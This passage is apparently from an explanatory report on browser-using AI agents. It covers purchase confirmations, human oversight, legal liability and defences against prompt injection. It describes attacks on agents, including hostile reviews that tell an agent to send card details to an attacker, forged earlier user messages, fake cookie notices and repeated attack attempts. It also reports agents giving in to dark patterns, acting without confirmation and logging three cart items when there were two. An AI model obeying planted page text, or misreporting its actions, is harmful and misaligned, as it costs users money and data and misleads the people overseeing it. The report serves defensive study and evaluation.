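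In another task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim. The correct payment was the claim minus the deductible (the part the customer pays), up to the policy's limit. The limit changed during the task. For example, on a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, the correct payment is $800 if the limit is $1,000, but $600 if it falls to $600.

Opus 5 checked the limit again without a reminder and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right, but nine of ten when the approval page showed the current policy. Sonnet's improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

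Opus 5 rechecked the facts in one task but almost never in the other, so an operator can't assume that a model that is careful in one application will be careful in another. These results don't show how often agents fail on live websites, because the researchers deliberately changed a relevant fact in the runs they compared.

People seem to cope better than agents with unexpected conditions. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered the conditions of web tasks and compared agents with people making their second attempt. People passed 75.0% of the altered tasks, against 44.5% for the strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This gap was smaller on the unaltered tasks, and the alterations lowered people's pass rate by only 5.7 percentage points.

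### Designs that steer the agent

Some websites push visitors towards a choice that benefits the site, for example by preselecting a monthly subscription when the customer wants a single packet. Designers call these manipulative features dark patterns. They differ from prompt injection because they target ordinary customers and don't rely on instructions to an AI.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns succeeded against agents more than 70% of the time. The study also gave the tasks to 200 people without telling them about the manipulation, which succeeded 31.0% of the time on generated pages and 33.4% on examples from real websites. Larger models and those with stronger reasoning were more susceptible, so an operator can't rely on a more capable model to avoid the problem.

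Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested 16 types of dark pattern on agents, people, and people supervising agents. The agents often failed to recognise the manipulation, and even when they did, they prioritised finishing the task over protecting the user. People gave in for different reasons, such as mental shortcuts and the habit of agreeing. Human supervision introduced new weaknesses, so the researchers don't consider it a complete solution.

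### One purchase, from search to delivery

How much a mistake matters depends partly on who can undo it. Take the earlier order of coffee filters, this time without a hostile review. The details vary between shops, but a typical purchase looks like this:

| Step | What changes | Who can reverse it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Search and compare | Nothing in the order | Nothing to reverse |
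| Add filters to the cart | The cart in the user's account | The agent or the user, until one of them places the order |
| Enter delivery and payment details | The draft order, and perhaps the saved address | The agent or the user can correct the details, but the shop may keep what it has received |
| Press "Place order" | The shop records the order and charges the card or reserves the money | The shop, which may let the user cancel until it packs the goods |
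| The shop sends the goods | The parcel is on its way | The user can return them within the shop's return period, which for most goods in the EU is at least 14 days after delivery |

Other purchases are harder to reverse. A restaurant may refuse to cancel a meal once it has started cooking, and a concert ticket may not be refundable.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an effect as irreversible if the agent's software can't restore the earlier state on its own. Sending an email or posting in a public channel qualifies, and so does pressing "Place order", even if the shop would agree to cancel. OpenAI's test of Operator was more lenient, counting an error as easily reversed if the user could fix it within minutes. The stricter definition is a better guide to when an agent should ask for confirmation, because a refund depends on someone else's cooperation.

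Researchers who test agents on live websites have to find the point in each task where the agent would do something irreversible. For *ClawBench* (2026), people identified the final request that would have an irreversible effect, and software blocked it before it reached the website. The researchers left out tasks they couldn't control this way, so the method doesn't cover every kind of online task.

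### What a confirmation has to show

For the coffee filters, the confirmation should come after the shop calculates the final price and just before the agent presses "Place order". OpenAI gave Operator a similar rule. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes instructions telling the model to ask before the last step of any task with external side effects, but not before adding items to a cart. This saves the user from approving steps that are easy to undo.

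The plan that Chrome shows the user at the start can reveal a misunderstanding, but it can't include a delivery charge that the shop hasn't calculated yet.

A message such as "Shall I complete your purchase?" gives the user almost nothing to check. A useful confirmation for this order would show:

- the exact product, size, quantity and seller;
- the total price, including tax and delivery;
- whether the payment will repeat;
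- the card, delivery address and expected date;
- whether the user can cancel, and until when.

Software should take these details from the checkout page at that moment, not from the agent's summary. The clinic test supports showing current values, although it showed them to a model rather than a person. If the price or any other detail changes after the user approves, the software should ask again.

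A confirmation that showed whether the payment repeats would also reveal a subscription the shop had preselected. People in the DECEPTICON tests resisted such tricks more often than agents did, but they were looking at the pages themselves. Someone who sees only the agent's description of the order may be unable to notice the trick.

Other actions need different details. For an email, the user needs to see each recipient's full address, the text and any attachments. For a consent screen, which can give an app lasting access, they need to see the app's name and its permissions.

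### How Chrome decides when to ask

Chrome uses both fixed rules and a model's judgement to decide when to involve the user. It has a list of sensitive websites, such as banks and sites with personal medical information, and always asks the user to confirm before the agent opens one. This rule depends on the site's address, not on the page's wording or the model's interpretation of the task, so Google can test it in advance.

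The list can't protect sensitive sites that Google has left off, and it doesn't control what the agent does after the user allows access. For example, a user who lets the agent open their bank's website hasn't yet seen any particular payment it might try to make.

Purchases and messages can happen on almost any website, so a list of sites isn't enough to control them. According to Parker, the agent "will try to pause" before such actions and either ask permission or have the user complete the step. Google's help page says Chrome may hand control to the user to make final payments, accept terms of service or create accounts, and is meant to ask before sending messages or changing the user's data.

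In an August 2026 post for business customers, Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit approval before "any high-stakes action". This is a stronger claim than the help page makes, and the help page warns that the safeguards offer no guarantee. It is therefore safer for users to assume that Chrome may not always ask first.

Deciding when to ask for confirmation is difficult because buttons with the same label can do very different things. "Continue" may open another form on one site and charge a card on another. *WebOperator* (2025) used simple rules to flag actions that might change something on a website, and a later check found that only about 37% of the flagged actions had done so. If a browser asked for approval at every such flag, nearly two-thirds of its requests would be unnecessary. Asking less often would reduce interruptions but risk missing an action that matters.

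### How often models ask

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI (2025) reported that the model that replaced it in May 2025 did so in 94% of cases on the same test, including every financial transaction.

The newest comparable figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). The three GPT-5.6 models asked for confirmation in 98% to 100% of the tests involving financial transactions, 98% to 99% of those involving high-stakes messages, and 93% to 94% of those involving other actions that needed it. The card doesn't say whether the tasks match the older ones, so the similar percentages don't prove that progress has stopped. GPT-5.2, an earlier model, had already scored 100%, 100% and 94% on the same test.

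OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 its confirmation policy as written instructions, which developers can adapt for their own applications. That makes the policy easy to update, but the model still has to recognise that an action falls under it.

As with hostile pages, small failure rates add up. If an agent asks for confirmation 93% of the time when it should, it has about a 52% chance of taking at least one of ten such actions without asking, assuming the cases are independent. Most of those unconfirmed actions would presumably be correct anyway, and the user is harmed only when the agent both makes a mistake and fails to ask.

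Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. The developer site Tenten reports that unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use safety test fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra. These figures don't show whether Astra asks for confirmation more reliably.

### Do people notice the mistake?

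OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. The model asked for confirmation at a similar rate, 92%, which suggests that OpenAI counted nearly every request as a prevented error. That would mean assuming that users read the request and notice the mistake.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. It reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people check a computer-using agent's work. In the first, employees of a large technology company used an agent that showed a log of its steps, screenshots and a live view of the browser.

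One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The final answer was wrong in 10 of the 12 completed attempts. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

Another participant wanted garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. If the agent had based a confirmation request on that log, it would have asked the participant to approve three items instead of the two in the cart.

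In the second study, participants judged finished tasks using different summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. Each type of summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

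The researchers then designed a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

As an illustration, if people caught half of the mistakes put in front of them, confirmations shown 93% of the time would prevent only about 47% of the model's mistakes. These studies were small, and their participants had to check the results of long searches. A wrong quantity or address should be easier to notice on a short, accurate confirmation.

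*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence in a study of 36 people supervising an agent on programming tasks. Participants were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Some made only general checks that couldn't reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Shopping requires less expertise than programming, but a wrong delivery date can look as plausible as a correct one.

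People also stop reading confirmation prompts when they appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. The paper studied only cases where something had gone wrong, so its figures don't measure how often approval succeeds.

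General warnings do little to solve this. *Are You Sure?* (2026) cites earlier security research showing that people often ignore fixed notices because they have seen too many of them.

Operator had a "watch mode" for sites such as email, where a mistake could be more serious, that paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. This can check that the user is present, but not that they are paying attention. Having to keep watching also removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do other things while the agent worked. Google nevertheless tells Chrome users that monitoring their tasks is the most important way to protect themselves.

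The evidence favours a few specific confirmations over constant supervision. An operator can reserve them for actions the agent can't undo, and can reduce the harm from a missed confirmation by giving the agent a card with a low spending limit.

### Who answers for the result

Google tells users on its help page, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including mistakes and unexpected purchases. A vendor's statement doesn't settle every dispute a user might have with a shop, a bank or the vendor itself, and the courts have only begun to consider agents.

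Amazon's case against Perplexity concerns the narrower question of who accesses a website when an agent uses a customer's account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district court granted the March injunction because Amazon hadn't authorised Perplexity's access, whether or not its customers had.

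The appeals court instead treated the user as the visitor, partly because of how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's own computer. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

Those facts could matter in later cases. With a cloud browser, the vendor's computers contact the shop, so a court might reach a different conclusion about who accessed it.

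The judges ruled narrowly. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (lawsuits over harm). They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

That leaves some risk for users. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the customers. The court was also concerned that Amazon's interpretation of the law might have exposed people to criminal liability for using an agent.

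The August ruling, which still stands, decided only that Amazon wasn't entitled to the injunction. It sent the lawsuit back to the district court for further proceedings.

The ruling also doesn't decide who pays if an agent orders 40 packets of coffee filters instead of four. The user would have to start with the shop's cancellation and return rules. Chrome marks the pages an agent visited in the browser's history and shows a log of its steps during the task, which might help the user explain what happened. The shop's order record is better evidence of what the agent bought, since an agent's log can be wrong about the contents of a cart.

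## Can the model or the browser stop a hijacked agent?

A well-trained model refuses most hostile instructions, but its developer can't guarantee that it will refuse every one. Software around the model can make certain actions impossible even for a fully hijacked agent. These limits also block some legitimate work, and someone has to write the rules that set them.

### Training and page scanning

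Developers train models on known attacks so that the models learn to keep to the user's request. According to Parker, Google does this with Gemini and also uses "spotlighting", which tells the model to prioritize the user's instructions over anything on a page.

Chrome adds a classifier, a separate model that scans every page the agent sees while the main model works out its next action. If the classifier flags content as a deliberate attempt to mislead the agent, Chrome stops the agent from acting on it. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything.

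Training and scanning both work best when an attack is easy to recognize. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested less obvious attacks, using 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply or made an ordinary request. Two of Meta's classifiers scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

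The researchers also compared Meta's Llama 3.3 model with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. The researchers suggest this may be because the training targeted the usual wording of injections.

In another test with 4,300 human-written injections, neither model sent anything. But SecAlign reported only 54.6% of the injections to the user as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the untrained version. These tests used emails instead of web pages, and Llama 3.3 is older than the models in current browser agents. The results still show that training against one kind of attack can leave a model no better, or even worse, at judging what its user has allowed.

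### The developers' own figures

Anthropic's published success rates for browser attacks have fallen quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its improved safeguards.

For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In the model's system card, Anthropic lists browser use among the areas where resistance to injection has improved most since Opus 4.8.

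That result doesn't show that Opus 5 is immune. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.8%, by the same calculation that gave Saban's upper bound of 2.6%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a graphical interface, which is similar to browser use but not the same. One attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

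Outside researchers have also had more success with injections than Anthropic's latest figures might suggest. Chen and colleagues' revised injections succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, although that is a different model from the one in Anthropic's figures, and their attacker had more help than a real one would.

There don't seem to be comparable figures for OpenAI's or Google's current browser agents. Parker describes an automated system that generates hostile websites and measures how often they derail Chrome's agent, but doesn't report the rate. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Iqbal (2026) notes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*.

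### How Chrome checks each action

Google assumes that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model that reads web pages, so it gives a second model a veto. Suppose a user asks Chrome's agent to reorder coffee filters:

1. The planner, a Gemini model, reads the shop's page and proposes an action, such as adding a packet to the cart.
2. The User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model, receives a description of that action but none of the page's unfiltered text. It decides whether the action serves the user's goal.
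3. If the critic approves, Chrome carries out the action. If not, the critic gives the planner feedback and the planner tries again.
4. After repeated rejections, the planner can hand control back to the user.

A hostile review could mislead the planner, but it can't reach the critic directly. The critic should reject a visit to the user's email, which has nothing to do with coffee. It would probably be more likely to miss an order for an overpriced packet from the wrong seller, since a short description of that order might still match the request. The critic is also a model, so it can make mistakes, and Google hasn't said how often it does.

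Agent Origin Sets add a limit on where the agent can go. For each task, Chrome's design keeps a read-only list of origins whose content the agent can read, and a read-and-write list of origins where it can also click and type. If a frame's origin is on neither list, Chrome doesn't show the frame to the model.

When the planner tries to visit a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page tries to send the browser elsewhere.

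Parker wrote in December 2025 that Chrome initially tracked only the read-and-write set. This is consistent with the University of Washington tests a few weeks later, in which Chrome's agent could read frames from other origins. In August 2026, Berschadski described the critic as part of auto browse and wrote that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". He didn't mention a separate read-only set, so it's unclear whether Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the agent.

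Even the full design would miss some third-party content. An advertising company's script can write text directly into the shop's page instead of putting it in a frame, and the browser then treats that text as the shop's own. Iqbal examined 1,270 real home pages and found that the browser's usual labels attribute 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, so hiding unrelated frames would not remove them.

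### Rules for what the browser may send

A browser can enforce stricter limits if it knows what each action means. This is hard to tell from a click, because clicking the same point on the screen might open a photo on one page and delete an account on another. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks the request that the click sends to the website. On Amazon, for example, placing an order sends a recognisable type of request to a particular address.

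Their system, ceLLMate, works like this:

1. A website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to actions such as "view cart" and "place order".
2. The developers or another trusted party write policies for those actions. One policy might allow an order only if the total is below a limit.
3. A language model reads the user's task and the available policies, but no web pages. It selects the smallest set of policies that the task needs and fills in details such as the spending limit.
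4. The user confirms the selection.
5. A browser extension checks every request and blocks those that the policies don't allow.

If the user set a $20 limit for coffee filters, a hijacked agent couldn't change the delivery address, because the task doesn't need a policy that allows it. The agent could still order the wrong filters for $19. ceLLMate can also count requests to stop an agent with a $50 limit from placing two $49 orders.

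To test ceLLMate, the researchers assumed that an attacker already fully controlled the agent. They wrote 12 scripts to carry out attacks from the WASP benchmark on GitLab, a site for sharing code. The attacks included deleting a project and giving an attacker access to one. The user's task required only reading and writing issues, GitLab's term for reports and requests. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

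All of those attacks required an action that the policies prohibited, so the test did not cover misuse of permitted actions. An agent allowed to comment on issues could still post private information in a comment.

ceLLMate made a series of page visits 7.25% to 15% slower, depending on the size of the sitemap. The models that selected policies chose exactly the right set in more than 94% of tasks in each category. They did less well on shopping tasks that also required a value such as a spending limit, getting everything right in 81% to 97% of cases. A missing policy would stop the agent from finishing, while an unnecessary one would give a hijacked agent more freedom. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks agents could complete with ceLLMate running.

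### Tracking where information came from

ceLLMate doesn't record whether a hostile review influenced a request. Information-flow control does this by labelling each piece of information and keeping track of the labels as the agent uses it. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, apply the method to browser agents.

In SPIDES, each part of a page has two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" if the website's operator vouches for the content and "untrusted" if, for example, a stranger wrote it. The reader label lists who may see the content.

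The agent's context, meaning everything the model has been given so far, has the same two labels. It starts as trusted and readable by anyone. Once anything untrusted is added, the context becomes untrusted for the rest of the task. If the context's permitted readers are the set C and a newly added item's are R, the context's new set is C ∩ R, the readers in both sets.

Suppose the coffee shop's page contains a product name and price, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's saved card. The shop labels the review untrusted and restricts the card details to the user and the shop. SPIDES shows the model the name and price but replaces the review and card details with numbered placeholders. The agent can ask to see either of them, and what it may do next depends on what it has seen:

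| What the model has seen | Context labels | Place the order at the shop | Send what it has seen to an unfamiliar site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price | Trusted; anyone may read | Allowed | Allowed |
| Name, price and card details | Trusted; user and shop may read | Allowed | Allowed |
| Name, price and review | Untrusted; anyone may read | Needs approval | Allowed |
| Everything | Untrusted; user and shop may read | Needs approval | Needs approval |

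Two rules produce these results. Clicking or submitting a form on a site the user trusts requires a trusted context, because the action might use the user's account. Sending information to an unfamiliar site requires either a trusted context or a destination that is permitted to read the information. If the review contains an instruction to send the card details to an attacker, neither condition is met, so SPIDES asks the user.

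SPIDES protects against hijacking but not against the model's own mistakes. In the second row, the agent has seen the card details and could send them to an unfamiliar site without approval, because no attacker could have influenced its decision.

The third row shows the main inconvenience. To find filters with good reviews, the agent has to read the reviews, and after that even an ordinary click on the shop's site needs approval. SPIDES can have a separate model with no tools read the reviews and write a summary for the user. But the main model can't use that summary to choose a product unless it reveals the text, which makes its context untrusted.

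*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) offers a more convenient compromise. The main model can query the separate model about hidden text, but the answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. Such an answer can't carry an instruction to visit another website, though a false one could still make the agent buy the wrong product.

Zverev and colleagues compared these approaches on 28 imitation websites, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker choose the model's response whenever it read untrusted text, so the model's training couldn't protect it. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models. Between 4.6% and 6.8% succeeded against content masking, and between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against Wang and colleagues' BrowserOS fix, which checks only transfers between origins.

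Agents using SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the five models, SPIDES had the highest completion rate of any configuration, including the one with no defence. This was partly because hiding passwords from Claude Opus 5.5 avoided some refusals by its safety filters. SPIDES needed on average 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for Wang and colleagues' fix.

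The perfect security result follows from the design if its assumptions hold. The researchers labelled every element on the websites themselves, and their simulated user always recognised an unsafe request. Real users often miss problems when they approve an agent's work. If a shop labelled its reviews as trusted, the protection against them would disappear. SPIDES also can't always distinguish recipients on the same website, so it might let an agent send private information to the wrong seller.

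### Showing the model one element at a time

Iqbal doubts that websites will provide reliable labels. Sites are slow to adopt even established security measures, and their owners can't label everything that other companies' scripts add after the page loads. Iqbal's system, INTACT, instead records in the browser which script created or changed each element, such as a button, link or paragraph.

INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a log of the steps chosen so far. The model decides whether the task needs that element and what to do with it. A hostile paragraph can affect only the decision about that paragraph. The software rejects any attempt to click a plain paragraph, since it isn't a button. INTACT also asks the user before it acts on an element from a third party.

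Iqbal simulated a hijacked agent by inserting attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and instructing the model to obey them. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. Only 12.8% got through INTACT's planner, and the software would have asked the user for consent before carrying them out. In most of these cases, the planner chose to click a "Continue" button that belonged to the attacker but looked like the next step in a form. On the same pages without attacks, INTACT would have asked the user about third-party elements in 112 of the 1,091 tasks.

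INTACT took a median of 83.2 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. It also cost about twice as much, though still less than a cent. Iqbal estimates that running many of the model's decisions in parallel would cut the time to 12.5 seconds.

INTACT also loses some ability to complete tasks. In 3.7% of tasks, a model acting as judge found the conventional plan suitable but not INTACT's. The true loss could be larger, because the judge was undecided about roughly a third of the plans and Iqbal didn't run any of them. INTACT can't compare values from different elements, so it couldn't work out which of three packets of filters was cheapest.

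INTACT trusts whatever the website itself delivers, which often includes users' reviews. The text of a hostile review still couldn't influence the decision about the "Place order" button, but the agent might click a link inside the review without asking. A browser that combined INTACT with labels like those in SPIDES would cover more cases than either does alone. The labels would identify the review as untrusted, and INTACT's records would identify an advertiser's text that the shop had failed to label.

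### Writing the plan before seeing the page

Another way to protect the planner is to keep it from seeing any web page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL, an earlier agent design that also partly inspired Chrome's critic. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request. A second model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where the search box is or whether a cookie notice has appeared. Ordinary software then follows the plan.

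Text on a page can't add an action that the planner didn't write. If the plan contains no step for opening the user's email, the agent won't open it.

The plan has to cover whatever might appear on the screen. Plans for computer tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for an earlier text-only benchmark. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that the agent didn't use in a given run.

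Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. That figure comes from 109 computer tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the system completed only 28%. Retrying is reasonable for changing a font size but much less so for placing an order, because an attempt that seems to have failed may already have charged the card.

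An attacker can also mislead the second model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, many plans include a step to close any cookie notice, so an advert that imitates one could lead the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a different model to check the result, but attacks got past both checks. Meng and colleagues argue that ceLLMate would stop this kind of attack because it checks the resulting request rather than what the screen shows.

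### The argument that agents may always be fooled

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can block every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the right way to handle information depends on who sends and receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is and what authority permits its use. An attacker can lie about any of these without writing anything that looks like a command.

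In the clinic example, suppose a note in the online diary says that a patient phoned to cancel Thursday's appointment. If the note is true, the private agent should free the slot. If a stranger made it up, freeing the slot would cancel an appointment the patient still wants.

When the agent can't check the note, it has the same evidence whether the note is genuine or false, so it must free the slot with the same probability, p, in both cases. It then obeys a false note with probability p and refuses a genuine one with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1. If the agent reduces the risk of obeying a false note to 10%, it will refuse 90% of genuine ones. A more intelligent model can't do better, because it can't get the missing evidence either.

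The proof assumes that some important claims can't be verified, and it doesn't show that every application has one. The clinic's software could record who wrote the note, or the receptionist could phone the patient. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can keep inventing new circumstances, while each check covers only some of them. This reply is informal, and its strength depends on how many checks an operator can add.

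Their experiments show how easily current models accept a false context. An automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant whose user hadn't authorised it to send anything. With up to three series of 15 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails it hadn't revised. Its best emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

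The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user. An email system could check whether the user had sent it, so these failures were avoidable. They show a weakness in the models more than the limit described in the proof.

The argument affects software limits differently from attempts to detect attacks, because it doesn't show that an attacker can break a rule the browser enforces. If ceLLMate's policies don't allow an agent to delete a project, a false claim on a page can't change that. But the rule will also block the deletion when a colleague has a genuine reason for it, which is the loss of usefulness the proof predicts. When SPIDES asks the user, it avoids that loss only if the user knows whether the request is genuine.

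An agent can still be tricked into misusing actions that the rules permit. The clinic's agent needs permission to move appointments, so a false note could still mislead it into moving one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend combining better training with software that checks claims against reliable records.

### Guarantees, costs and who writes the rules

| Defence | What still holds if hostile text fools the model | Main cost | Who writes the rules |
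|---|---|---|---|
| Training and classifiers | No guarantee | False alarms and missed attacks | The model's developer |
| Chrome's critic | No guarantee, but the critic may veto the action | No published figure | Google |
| Agent Origin Sets | The agent stays on origins that Chrome considers relevant | No published figure | Google's software, for each task |
| ceLLMate | The browser blocks actions outside the selected policies | Page visits 7.25–15% slower | Websites or administrators; the user confirms |
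| SPIDES | Hostile text can't use an account or leak private data without approval | 1.84 approvals per completed task | Websites label content; the user lists trusted sites |
| INTACT | Text in one element can't choose an action on another | Planning takes 83.2 seconds instead of 2.5 | INTACT's developer; the user approves third-party steps |
| CaMeL for computer use | The agent can't take an action missing from its plan | 28% of tasks completed on the first attempt | The planning model, for each task |

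The guarantees in the table depend on correct rules and on software that enforces them properly. For example, ceLLMate offers no extra protection for actions that a website leaves out of its sitemap.

Training offers no guarantee, but it works on any website without the owner's help and can reduce misuse of permitted actions, which ceLLMate can't prevent. It also means fewer hostile requests reach the user for approval. Developers therefore have good reason to combine it with software limits.

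People who use Chrome's agent already have its trained model, page classifier, critic and origin limits. ceLLMate, SPIDES and INTACT are research prototypes with public code. ceLLMate and SPIDES also need information from each website, which could take years to become common. Meng and colleagues argue against waiting for websites to offer MCP tools because most websites took about two decades to adopt TLS, the encryption behind https addresses. The same argument applies to agent sitemaps.

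As with task-limited authorisation, a company can add these defences to its own applications without waiting for other websites. The clinic rents its online diary, so the supplier would be best placed to add them, because it knows which parts of each page its own staff wrote and which came from patients.
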